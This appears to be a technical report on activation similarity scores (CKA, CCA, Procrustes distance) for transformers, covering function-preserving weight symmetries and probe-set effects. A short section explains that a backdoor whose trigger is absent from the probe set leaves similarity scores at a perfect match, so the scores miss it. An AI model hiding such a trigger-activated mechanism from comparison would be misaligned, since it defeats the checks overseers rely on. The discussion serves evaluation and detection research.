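# Activation similarity in transformers and why it does not establish that two networks compute the same function

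## What activation similarity scores measure and what "same function" means

Activation similarity compares neural networks by what happens inside them. A researcher runs two networks on the same inputs (the probe set), records the vector each network computes for each input at a chosen internal site (its activation), and reduces the two sets of vectors to a single score. A high score means the two networks arrange those inputs in a similar way. Researchers often also take it as evidence that the networks, or the parts being compared, do the same job.

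Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, report that one such score, CKA, is widely used to compare layers within a network, similar networks trained differently, and networks of different architecture trained on the same data. More recently, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, trained small language models on artificial grammars, starting some of them on a fragment of the grammar. They concluded from the alignment of the models' internal representations that training on a fragment first leads to representations that better reflect the grammar's structure. Whether a high score can also show that two networks compute the same function depends on what the score measures and what "same" means.

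### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of fixed length, called the model's width. This vector is the initial value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output.

A layer usually has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. Each attention head multiplies every token's vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the second token's value contributes to the first token's result. Softmax turns these dot products into weights that sum to 1, and the head uses those weights to average the values. An output matrix then maps the average back to the full width, and the model adds the result to the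 stream.

The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network), handles each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries of the intermediate vector are its neurons. Most current models also normalise the vector before each part by rescaling it to a standard size and then multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. At the end, a last matrix turns the stream into one number (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

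A researcher can record activations from the residual stream after a layer, a head's output, or the MLP neurons. The choice of site affects the similarity score, even between neighbouring points in the same layer.

### From activations to a score

Activation similarity scores compare two matrices, X and Y, one from each network. Each matrix has one row per input and one column per dimension. The rows represent the same inputs in the same order, but the number of columns can differ. In a language model, a row is often a single token in its context, so a modest amount of text gives many rows. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) obtained 75,804 rows from 3,000 sentences.

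Subtracting one network's activation matrix from another's doesn't work as a comparison because their columns don't correspond. Neuron 17 in one network has no natural counterpart in another. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) gives this as the reason for using similarity measures, which differ mainly in how they handle the mismatch.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then repeats this, requiring each new pair to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. SVCCA (singular vector CCA) first discards the directions in which each network's activations vary least, typically keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then runs CCA on the rest.

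**Procrustes distance** is the gap that remains between two clouds of points after rotating or reflecting one to lie as close as possible to the other. It equals the minimum of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and there is no upper limit.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience and doesn't require matching dimensions between networks. The researcher makes a table for each network showing how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two tables. The researcher also chooses which similarity measure and which correlation to use.

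**Nearest-neighbour overlap** uses only local information. For each input, it finds the k inputs with the closest activations in each network, then computes the share of neighbours that appear in both lists.

**Linear CKA** (centered kernel alignment) is the score that Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks, and the one that comes up most often in what follows. After subtracting each column's mean, one computes

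CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The result lies between 0 and 1. A small example shows what it responds to. Suppose that three networks assign these two-dimensional activations to four inputs:

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (3, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

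Network A puts the inputs at the corners of a square. B stretches that square threefold along one axis, and C turns A's square by 45 degrees. Every column already has mean zero. To compare A and B, let X be A's activations and Y be B's. XᵀX is diagonal, with entries 4 and 4, so its norm is √32, about 5.66. YᵀY is diagonal, with entries 36 and 4, so its norm is √1312, about 36.22. YᵀX has diagonal entries 12 and 4, whose squares sum to 160. The score is 160 / (5.66 × 36.22), or 0.78. The same calculation for A and C gives exactly 1, although no column of C matches a column of A.

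We can also get the 160 by comparing inputs. In network A, the dot product of an input with itself is 2, with the opposite corner −2, and with each of the other two corners 0. In B, these numbers are 10, −10, and 8 or −8. Multiplying the two 4 × 4 tables of dot products entry by entry and summing the results gives 160 again. The two calculations agree for any pair of matrices, so comparing every feature in X with every feature in Y also compares how the two networks relate the inputs to one another. This is why linear CKA doesn't require matching neurons.

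CKNNA, a local variant of CKA, restricts these sums to pairs of inputs that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both networks. If every pair qualifies, it reduces to ordinary CKA. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes both measures and credits CKNNA to Huh and colleagues.

Kornblith and colleagues found that linear CKA is a weighted form of CCA, in which agreement along a principal direction of the activations counts in proportion to the variance that direction carries in both networks. A few high-variance directions can therefore determine the score. When the researchers compared image classifiers trained from different random starts, the shared part had far fewer dimensions than the activations did. In the penultimate layer it had about ten, the number of classes in the dataset.

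CKA is also a cosine, calculated between the two tables of dot products treated as long vectors. A high cosine can make the tables look more alike than they are. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of 53 measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that a cosine of 0.95 still corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. The 0.78 in the example corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees.

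### Which differences a score ignores

For networks A and B, CCA gives a perfect score of 1, because stretching an axis does not change any correlation, while linear CKA gives 0.78 and the Procrustes distance is 4. For A and C, all three measures give a perfect match, even though C also differs from A.

Klabunde and colleagues use this to classify measures. A measure is invariant to a group of transformations if applying any of them to either activation matrix does not change the score, so it cannot distinguish activations that differ only by such a transformation. The table below follows their survey, with qualifications from Kornblith and colleagues for SVCCA.

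| Measure | Reordering neurons | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Adding a constant vector | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| SVCCA | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores | only if the retained directions stay the same |
| Procrustes distance | ignores | ignores | registers, unless rescaled first | registers, unless centred first | registers |
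| RSA | ignores, with the usual similarities | depends on the similarity chosen | ignores, with the usual correlations | depends on the similarity chosen | registers |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (cosine) | ignores | ignores | ignores | registers | registers |
| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores | registers |

Researchers have disagreed about the last column. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA in 2017, wanted a score to ignore every invertible linear map because such a map need not change what the network computes. If a layer multiplies its input X by weights W, then replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W changes nothing downstream. For example, the next layer can undo the stretch in network B by dividing one coordinate by three.

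Kornblith and colleagues replied by proving that any similarity score unaffected by invertible linear maps is the same for all full-rank activations once the width reaches the number of inputs. If X and Y are activation matrices for n inputs, each with p columns and rank n, then p is at least n, and each matrix can be made square and invertible by adding rows in the directions its existing rows miss. Multiplying the inverse of the enlarged X by the enlarged Y gives an invertible matrix A with XA = Y. The score must therefore treat X and Y alike, whichever networks produced them, so it carries no information.

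With three inputs and two-dimensional activations, each network produces a triangle, and a linear map plus a shift can turn any triangle into any other. CCA on centred data therefore gives every pair of triangles a perfect score. Centring removes one dimension, so this happens at a width one smaller than the theorem requires. At a realistic width of 4,096, with one vector kept per prompt, it takes more than four thousand prompts before CCA can distinguish between sets of activations. Recording a vector for every token easily provides that many, so the theorem is less of an obstacle for language models than for the convolutional image networks that Kornblith and colleagues mostly had in mind, where a layer can have more neurons than the training set has examples.

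Their second argument does not depend on the number of inputs. Gradient descent is sensitive to scale because, in the linear case, it makes progress first along the directions of greatest variance. Networks trained from different random starts also develop similar large principal components, so the distances between inputs carry information that an invariant score ignores. They therefore argued that a score should ignore only rotations and uniform scaling.

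These are good reasons to prefer CKA as a description of learned representations, but they do not answer Raghu's point about function. A score that changes under invertible linear maps will sometimes change even when the next layer cancels the map exactly. How many such maps a transformer permits depends on its weight symmetries, which are the changes to its weights that leave its input-output function unchanged.

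### Three meanings of "the same"

Someone who says that two networks are the same may be making any of three claims.

The weakest sense of "same function" is agreement on the probe set, meaning that the networks have similar activations or outputs on the inputs that were tested. Agreement of outputs on a stated set or distribution of inputs is behavioural similarity. It is easier to measure than agreement of activations because outputs have fixed meanings, so the same column stands for "cat" in both networks. Klabunde and colleagues warn against using the measures above on outputs because any score that ignores the order of columns would rate a confident "cat" and a confident "dog" as equivalent.

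Functional identity is a much stronger claim, that two networks give the same output for every possible input. No finite list of agreeing outputs establishes it without further assumptions about the networks, because they can agree on every input tested and still differ on others. The standard example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger in the input sets off. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly looser definition, in which two models are equivalent if one's output is always the other's multiplied by a fixed positive number. Multiplying a language model's logits this way would preserve the ranking of possible next tokens but change their probabilities.

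The third claim is that the networks use the same internal mechanism. Two programs can give the same output for every whole number n but work differently, as when one adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop and the other computes n(n + 1)/2. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour by the steps it carries out, usually care about this sense of "same function", which is the hardest to define precisely. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues hold that a similarity score should not depend on whether a mechanism is in one neuron or many, or in one layer or several. Their definition of equivalence is based only on inputs and outputs, so it treats the loop and the formula as the same. Someone who wants to know what each layer does will want a stricter definition.

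Two networks that carry out all the same steps compute the same function, and two that compute the same function give the same outputs on any probe set, but neither implication holds in reverse.

Activation similarity does not fit neatly into this order. Klabunde and colleagues explain that if two networks give clearly different outputs on some inputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks with similar outputs can still have quite different activations. Similar outputs may also reflect an easy set of inputs, and the same two networks could give different outputs on unusual ones.

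A high activation score also does not guarantee similar outputs, because the measure may ignore a difference that changes the output. Suppose a fourth network D multiplies all of network A's activations by −1, and the next layer in both networks outputs "yes" when the first coordinate is positive. Linear CKA between A and D is 1, but the two networks give opposite outputs on all four inputs. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one generally cannot expect representational and functional measures to correlate. This conclusion concerns what to assume in advance and leaves open how well the measures correlate in trained networks.

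### The case for comparing activations

Activation similarity scores are practical because they don't require matching individual neurons between networks. The two networks can have different widths, depths or architectures, as long as both accept the same inputs. This is useful for comparing language models with different designs, since there may be no direct way to compare their weights. Linear CKA also takes little compute, since it needs only a forward pass through each network and a few matrix products, with no training or matrix decomposition.

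There is also evidence that the scores reflect real similarities between networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starts and checked, for each layer of one copy, whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one in the same position. It was 99.3% of the time using linear CKA, compared with 45.4% using linear regression from one network's activations to the other's and between 1.4% and 15.1% using the CCA and SVCCA scores.

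CKA's advantage over other measures on image networks does not carry over to transformers. In the same test on ten translation models, each with an encoder of twelve sublayers, linear CKA's accuracy ranged from 73.6% to 95.6%, depending on where in the sublayer the activations came from. Its accuracy was lowest on the residual stream after the sublayer's output was added, where the mean squared CCA score reached 95.2%. All the measures did far better than the one in twelve expected from guessing, so the models do share some structure.

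Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of an image classifier two, four or eight times. Doubling improved accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but the eightfold version fell to 91.3%, and linear CKA showed that more than half of its layers were nearly the same as the last one. They then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. Its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed what the similarity scores had suggested, that the later layers were adding nothing useful.

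The layer-matching test is limited as evidence about function because it includes no pair of networks known to compute different things. It compares networks trained on the same task, on the assumption that layers in the same position should be the most alike, so it cannot show how often networks that compute different things would score high. Choosing another measure does not solve this problem either. Klabunde and colleagues compiled the existing comparative tests and found no measure that stands out across them, and they note that different measures can give materially different results on the same two models.

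Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose a similarity score that uses only the weights of a modified kind of transformer. In a figure caption comparing it with the alternatives, they object that activation-based similarity, though tempting, is "sensitive to both the distribution and weight symmetries like cross-layer structure". This is a parenthetical remark, and the caption gives no derivation. Elsewhere the paper groups scores on activations with scores on outputs as "behavioural similarity", even though a weight symmetry can change activations but by definition leaves outputs unchanged.

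The remark makes two claims that need different tests. Changing the probe set while keeping both networks fixed can show that a score depends on the input distribution. To show that it depends on weight symmetries, one has to change the weights without changing the function. The second test also applies to cross-layer structure, the way a computation is divided among successive layers, but only when two different divisions compute the same function.

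## Weight changes that keep a transformer's function but alter its activations

In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) count a weight change as a symmetry only if it preserves the network's function for all values of the weights. The architecture alone therefore determines which changes qualify, and anyone can apply them to a trained model without data or further training.

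Most of these weight changes multiply one weight matrix by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse, so that the two cancel as described earlier. Nonlinear functions, normalisation and position encoding each prevent some invertible matrices from cancelling, so the available changes differ from site to site.

### Neurons and heads

The simplest change is to reorder the neurons of an MLP. Swapping two columns of its first matrix and the matching two rows of its second swaps two neurons without changing the MLP's output. This reordering doesn't affect any of the scores in the previous section.

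Swapping attention heads within a layer also leaves the network's function unchanged, because the model adds their outputs together. The swap doesn't affect a similarity score computed on all of the layer's heads at once, but it can change the result of comparing head 3 in one network with head 3 in another. That pairing is arbitrary unless the two networks share part of their training.

The weights inside an attention head can be changed much more freely. Let W_V be the matrix that produces the values and W_O the output matrix. For any invertible matrix N, replacing W_V with W_V N and W_O with N⁻¹W_O changes every value vector v to vN but leaves the head's output the same. This works because the head only takes weighted averages of the values between the two matrices, so N passes through the averaging and N⁻¹ cancels it. In a head with 128 coordinates, N has 16,384 entries to choose.

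A similar change is possible for queries and keys. Their dot products depend on the weights only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so replacing W_Q with W_Q Mᵀ and W_K with W_K M⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves them unchanged. Queries stretch in the directions where keys shrink, and the attention pattern (how much weight each token gives to the others) stays the same.

Rotary position encoding, which most current language models use, restricts this second freedom. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the dot product depends on the distance between tokens. These rotations come between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, so M now cancels only if it commutes with all of them. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leaves one rotation and one scale factor for each pair.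 *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) calculates that the freedom falls from about D² numbers to D, where D is the head's dimension. For a head with 128 coordinates, that is a drop from 16,384 to 128. Values don't go through the rotary step, so N can still be any invertible matrix.

Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. The heads in a group must then use the same N and M. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, therefore count one free value rotation for each key–value head rather than for each query head.

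### Gated MLPs

An MLP applies a nonlinear function between its two weight matrices, so a change to the first matrix can be canceled in the second only if it can pass through that function. With ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the MLP's output unchanged.

Llama-style models use a gated design called SwiGLU. It multiplies the input by two matrices, applies a smooth nonlinear function to one result (the gate), multiplies the two results entry by entry, and sends the product through a third matrix. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, uses a symmetry of this design. Multiplying one neuron's weights by c in the matrix that doesn't produce the gate, and dividing its weights in the third matrix by c, leaves the output unchanged. Because c can be negative,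 even the sign of a gated neuron's activation can change without affecting the function.

Later weights can't undo a rotation that mixes neurons. As Bento and Seabra explain, the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, and multiplying two rotated vectors entry by entry doesn't give the same result as rotating their product. So only the order, sign and scale of gated neurons can change without changing the network's function.

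### The residual stream

Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so a change of basis there must involve all layers at once. For a rotation or reflection R, the change multiplies the embedding matrix and every matrix that writes to the stream by R, and every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) sets out these rules for attention. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) shows that all layers must share the same R because the skip connections carry the stream past each layer unmodified, so the stream must use the same basis before and after each layer.

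Whether the rotation preserves the function exactly depends on the normalisation. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation doesn't change, but the learned gains that follow don't commute with R. If we fold the gains into the matrices that come next and set every gain to 1, any rotation preserves the function.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, which removes the vector's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Van Nierop concludes that R must keep that direction fixed. His derivation omits the gains, which need the same treatment as before. Tran and colleagues add that a LayerNorm model permits all rotations only after it is rewritten.

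Three smaller freedoms follow directly from the definitions of the two normalisers:

- Multiplying everything that enters the stream by one constant makes no difference, because the next normalisation divides it out (apart from a tiny constant that implementations add for numerical stability).
- Raising one gain and lowering the matching rows of the next matrices stretches the normalised vector along one coordinate.
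- In a LayerNorm model, nothing ever reads the part of the stream along (1, 1, …, 1), so the matrices that write to the stream can put anything there.

The table collects these changes and the response of two scores to each.

| Weight change | Activations that change | Linear CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder MLP neurons | MLP neurons swap places | ignores | ignores |
| Reorder heads | Heads swap places | ignores, if computed on all heads together | ignores, if computed on all heads together |
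| Invertible N between values and output | Values and their averages become multiples by N | registers, unless N only rotates and scales uniformly | ignores |
| Invertible M between queries and keys, without rotary encoding | Queries become multiples by Mᵀ, keys by M⁻¹ | registers, unless M only rotates and scales uniformly | ignores |
| The same, with rotary encoding | Each coordinate pair turns; query pairs stretch as key pairs shrink | registers any unequal stretching | ignores |
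| Rescale a ReLU or gated neuron | That neuron's activation scales; a gated neuron can also change sign | registers the scaling | ignores |
| Move gains into the next matrices | Normalised vectors stretch along single coordinates | registers | ignores |
| Rotate the residual stream | The stream, head outputs and MLP outputs rotate | ignores | ignores |
| Scale the residual stream | The stream, head outputs and MLP outputs scale uniformly | ignores | ignores |
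| Write along (1, 1, …, 1), LayerNorm only | One direction of the stream takes arbitrary values | registers | registers that one direction at most |

Procrustes distance and nearest-neighbour overlap respond to these changes much as linear CKA does, except that uniform scaling also changes Procrustes distance unless the researcher rescales the activations first. Of these changes, only renumbering the heads affects attention patterns.

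The symmetries make only a small share of a model's weights redundant. Van Nierop counts 1,473,409 redundant parameters in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, or 1.3% of the total, and 201 million in the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, or 0.3%. The LLaMA figure should be about 118 million, because the count includes transformations of the queries and keys that LLaMA's rotary encoding rules out. Even with so few redundant parameters, a single badly placed scale factor can change an activation similarity score a great deal.

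### How far a rescaling can lower CKA

The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose a head has two value coordinates that are uncorrelated across the probe set and have equal variance. We multiply the first by 3 and the second by 1/3, and adjust the output matrix to compensate. X denotes the original values and Y the new ones.

With the variances set to 1, and leaving out the number of inputs (which cancels), XᵀX is the identity matrix, with norm √2, or 1.41. YᵀY has diagonal entries 9 and 1/9, with norm 9.00. YᵀX has diagonal entries 3 and 1/3, whose squares sum to 9.11. Linear CKA is therefore 9.11 / (1.41 × 9.00), or about 0.72, even though the two heads compute exactly the same function.

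For n such coordinates with scale factors d₁, …, dₙ, the same steps give

CKA = Σdᵢ² / (√n · √Σdᵢ⁴)

Suppose n is 128 and only one coordinate is scaled. Scaling it by 3 gives a score of 0.83, by 10 gives 0.20, and by 30 gives 0.10. As the factor grows, the score tends to 1/√128, or about 0.09.

Rotary encoding reduces this effect only slightly for queries and keys. Scaling up one pair of query coordinates and scaling down the corresponding key pair to compensate leaves the head's function unchanged. As the query pair comes to dominate the other 63, CKA between the original and rescaled queries falls towards 0.125. CKA on the keys stays above 0.99, because shrinking one pair towards zero hardly affects the keys as a whole.

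Kim rescaled trained models in this way to test gradients rather than activations. Researchers often use the size of the gradient (how steeply the loss changes as the weights change) to judge which attention heads matter. Kim scaled the heads of text classifiers by different factors, adjusted the paired matrices to compensate, and checked that no predicted label changed. Across 66 single-layer tests, the three heads with the largest gradients before rescaling and the three with the largest gradients afterward had a median overlap of one in three.

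Removing heads based on gradient rankings can seriously reduce accuracy. In Kim's most extreme case, two versions of a sentiment classifier built on ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, made identical predictions. The rankings were used to select 22 heads to remove from each version, and the two selections differed in four heads. Accuracy after removal was 50.92% with one selection and 94.84% with the other. Ranking heads by switching them off and measuring the effect on the output gave the same top three before and after rescaling in all 66 single-layer tests. The gradients depended on how the weights expressed the function, as do activations inside a head.

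### The full symmetry group of one attention layer

There might be further changes that nobody has noticed. For a single attention layer without position encoding, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that there are essentially none. Two layers with the same number of heads give the same output for every sequence of vectors, of every length, exactly when one can reorder the heads of the first and find invertible matrices M and N for each head such that the second layer's weights are

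W_Q Mᵀ, W_K M⁻¹, W_V N and N⁻¹W_O.

The proof uses the fact that a head depends only on two products, A = W_Q W_Kᵀ (where it attends) and B = W_V W_O (what it passes on). Its main step shows that if a sum of heads with different A is zero for every input, then every B is zero. Because the two layers compute the same function, their difference is zero for every input, so each head's A must also occur in the other layer, together with the same B. Two factorizations of a rank-D matrix with inner dimension D can differ only by an invertible D × D matrix, which gives M and N.

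The theorem requires that a head's dimension not exceed the model's width, that the products have the highest rank the head's dimension allows, and that no two heads in a layer have the same A. Two heads with the same A would attend identically, so moving part of the first head's output to the second would leave their sum unchanged. Random weights satisfy these conditions with probability 1, which is why the 2026 paper describes the result as holding "outside a negligible subset" of weight settings. Trained weights are not random, however, and the theorem covers only exact equality. If two heads attend in nearly the same way, some weight changes outside the list can alter the function only very slightly.

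The 2026 paper extends the theorem to models with position encoding. Sinusoidal encoding, which adds a fixed vector for each position before attention begins, only shifts the inputs and leaves the symmetries unchanged. With rotary encoding, the only query–key freedom left is a scale and a rotation for each coordinate pair, again under conditions on rank and distinctness.

Both theorems concern a single layer that can receive any vectors as input. Inside a model, a layer receives only the vectors that earlier layers produce, and two layers could give the same outputs on all of those vectors but different outputs on others. Tran and colleagues know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

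### The problem for CKA inside a head

Since N can be any invertible matrix, a similarity score on a head's values must be unaffected by invertible linear maps to stay the same when the function does. Linear CKA can change under these maps. CCA is invariant to them, which is why Kornblith and colleagues rejected it.

These objections are weaker for a head's values than for whole layers. A head with 128 coordinates is far too narrow for the theorem about width to matter. The other objection is that variance carries information, but a symmetry can set the variance along a direction in a head's values to anything, so the variance is informative only if training determines it.

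Although CKA can give a low score to the values of two heads that compute the same function, CCA can give a perfect score when the functions differ. Multiplying W_V by N without changing W_O generally changes the head's function, but CCA between the old and new values is still 1. The values alone don't determine what the head contributes, because that also depends on W_O.

One way to avoid this problem is to record the head's output after W_O, where M and N have cancelled. In an RMSNorm model, the only listed changes that still affect this output are rotation and uniform scaling of the residual stream, and linear CKA is unaffected by both. Attention patterns are even easier to compare. Their entries refer to token positions, so once each head is matched to one in the other network, their patterns can be compared entry by entry. For a gated MLP, the corresponding place to record is the output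 of its last matrix.

### Whether training settles the basis

One defense of using CKA on values, queries and keys is that a symmetry allows extreme rescalings but doesn't make them likely. Training might bring networks close to particular bases, and rescaling by a factor of 30 might never occur.

Weight decay tends to favor rotations over other invertible maps. It shrinks the weights a little at every step, roughly as a penalty on the sum of their squares would. Bento and Seabra point out that rotations leave this penalty unchanged and other invertible maps generally don't. For example, suppose the incoming and outgoing weights of one value coordinate each have squared length a. Multiplying the incoming weights by 3 and dividing the outgoing weights by 3 keeps the function the same but raises their combined penalty from 2a to about 9.1a.

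The argument extends to whole matrices. Among all factorizations of the same full-rank product W_V W_O, the weight decay penalty is smallest when W_VᵀW_V = W_O W_Oᵀ, and any two factorizations that satisfy this equation differ only by a rotation. If weight decay had fully minimized the penalty in two networks with functionally identical heads, linear CKA between their values would be 1. Real training also reduces the loss and stops after a set number of steps, so it may not reach this minimum.

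The optimiser also affects the basis in which a network ends up. Morrow notes that plain gradient steps have no component along symmetry directions, because the loss is flat there. The starting weights then have a lasting influence on that basis. Momentum and adaptive methods can move along these directions, and they did so in Morrow's small training runs.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, is also sensitive to the basis because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Rotating the weights, taking a step and rotating back therefore gives a different result from taking the step directly. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) build an optimiser that chooses this rotation, and report that models reach a given loss 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as with a standard version of Adam.

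None of this singles out one basis inside a head. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, observe that rotations within a head receive no gradient signal. To create a preferred direction, they had to add fixed biases to the queries and values. They also say that these rotations leave activations unchanged, which is true of a head's output but not of its queries, keys and values. Rotations do not change linear CKA, but uneven stretching can. Weight decay is the only mechanism discussed here that we have a clear reason to expect will limit such stretching during training.

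### Recording from the residual stream

A second reply is to compare residual streams instead of activations inside heads. Function-preserving changes to values, queries, keys and MLP neurons all cancel before they reach the stream. In a model with RMSNorm, the remaining freedoms in the table are rotation and uniform scaling, which are exactly the transformations that leave linear CKA unchanged. Linear CKA is therefore well suited to comparing RMSNorm residual streams, as far as the known symmetries within layers are concerned.

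LayerNorm removes the residual stream's component along (1, 1, …, 1) before any layer uses it, so a weight change can make that component vary enormously across inputs without affecting the output. The component would then dominate the variance and could pull linear CKA close to zero. CKA's own centring doesn't prevent this, because it subtracts each coordinate's mean over the inputs. The problem goes away if the mean of each vector's coordinates is subtracted first, as LayerNorm does.

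The residual stream is also a poor place to study a single component. It is a running total, so a high score there can't show that a given head in one network matches a given head in another. The site with the fewest symmetries is also not always the most informative. In Kornblith and colleagues' translation models, linear CKA matched layers less well on the residual stream than at some other sites.

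### How far trained models differ

Algebra can identify which activation differences are possible between networks that compute the same function, but not how large those differences are in trained models. One could test this directly by fitting a linear map between the value vectors of matching heads in two trained models and checking how much more it stretches some directions than others.

The nearest evidence comes from Tran and colleagues (2026), who took six-layer image and text classifiers with four heads per layer, reinitialized the first attention layer, and retrained it with the rest of the network frozen. They then interpolated between the weights of pairs of retrained models. When two networks use different bases, the loss rises along the path between them. The size of this rise, called the barrier, roughly indicates how mismatched the bases are.

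Matching the order of the heads left between 41% and 96% of the original barrier, depending on the dataset, the position encoding and whether the barrier was measured in loss or accuracy. Also rotating the coordinates inside each head into alignment reduced it to 10–16%, and refining the alignment further reduced it to 7–12%. The retrained heads had evidently learned different bases, and most of the mismatch was of a kind that does not affect linear CKA. That is encouraging for CKA, but the models were small and the frozen layers gave both networks the same residual stream. The search for general maps also began from the best rotation, so it may have missed solutions with much more stretching.

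Kim's measurements of eight public models also suggest mild differences. Equalising the norms of paired matrices required scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077. By the formula above, factors in that range can't bring linear CKA below about 0.97 if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. But these factors describe the balance within each model, and each applies to a whole pair of matrices, so they wouldn't show whether one coordinate within a head is much larger than the rest.

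Larger differences can arise after training. Kim lists several compression methods that begin by changing the weights without changing the function. Some equalise the ranges of weights in adjacent layers or shift scale from activations into weights, so that both can be stored in fewer bits with less error. Another rotates the model's internal vectors before deleting rows and columns. The rotation would not affect CKA, but the uneven rescaling would. A low CKA score between a model and its compressed copy could therefore come partly from rescaling that had no effect on the output before rounding.

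## How the choice and number of inputs change the score

An activation similarity score can change just as much when the weights stay fixed and only the inputs change. Consider two units, one that outputs the first coordinate of its input, x₁, and one that outputs the second, x₂. Each unit's activation matrix has a single column, so once the means are subtracted, linear CKA reduces to

CKA = (Σ x₁x₂)² / (Σ x₁² · Σ x₂²)

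where the sums run over the probe set. This is the squared correlation between x₁ and x₂.

Suppose both coordinates only take the values 1 and −1. If the probe set contains each of the four combinations once, the correlation and the score are both 0. With eight inputs, where (1, 1) and (−1, −1) occur three times each and the two mixed combinations once each, the correlation is 0.5 and the score is 0.25. If the coordinates always agree or always disagree, the score is 1. In a language model, x₁ might mark French text and x₂ accented letters. The two units would be almost identical on a mixture of English and French news, but adding Spanish text would make them differ more often.

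The same dependence holds for whole layers. If two linear layers multiply the same input by matrices A and B, and C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, then

CKA = ‖BᵀCA‖² / (‖AᵀCA‖ · ‖BᵀCB‖)

C appears in every factor, so the score depends on the probe set as well as on A and B. Klabunde and colleagues accordingly define representational similarity for a fixed set of inputs.

### Mechanisms that no probe input activates

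Suppose one network is a copy of another with an added mechanism that contributes exactly zero unless the input contains some trigger. On probe inputs without the trigger, the two networks have equal activations at every site, so every similarity measure gives a perfect match, whether there are a thousand inputs or a billion. A backdoor has this effect when the probe set lacks its trigger. Mechanisms that a model uses only for reading Korean have nearly the same effect when all the probe texts are in English.

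Drawing the probe set at random from the inputs a model receives in use helps detect common mechanisms but not rare ones. If a trigger occurs once in a million inputs, a random probe set of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including it. Even if the probe set includes the trigger, the score may hardly change. For example, if 10,000 activations are spread evenly over 1,000 directions and the mechanism moves one activation away from the mean by the length of a typical activation, linear CKA between the two networks falls from 1 to about 0.9999.

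### Too few inputs

A small probe set can also produce a high similarity score for unrelated activations. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two unrelated sets of random activations, each with 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions. Linear CKA between them was 0.976.

The cause is easiest to see in the tables of dot products, because CKA is the cosine between them. Suppose each activation has d independent coordinates with variance 1.

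1. On the diagonal of each table, an activation multiplies itself, which gives a value near d. Here that is about 8,192.
2. Off the diagonal, two unrelated activations multiply each other. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of √d, or about 91.
3. A table for n inputs has n diagonal entries and n(n − 1) others. The squared diagonal entries sum to about nd² and the rest to about n(n − 1)d, so the diagonal holds a share d / (d + n − 1) of the total. For 200 inputs that is 97.6%.
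4. The diagonals of the two tables are nearly the same, because any activation is similar to itself in any network. The other entries are unrelated and cancel in the sum. The cosine is therefore about equal to the diagonal's share.

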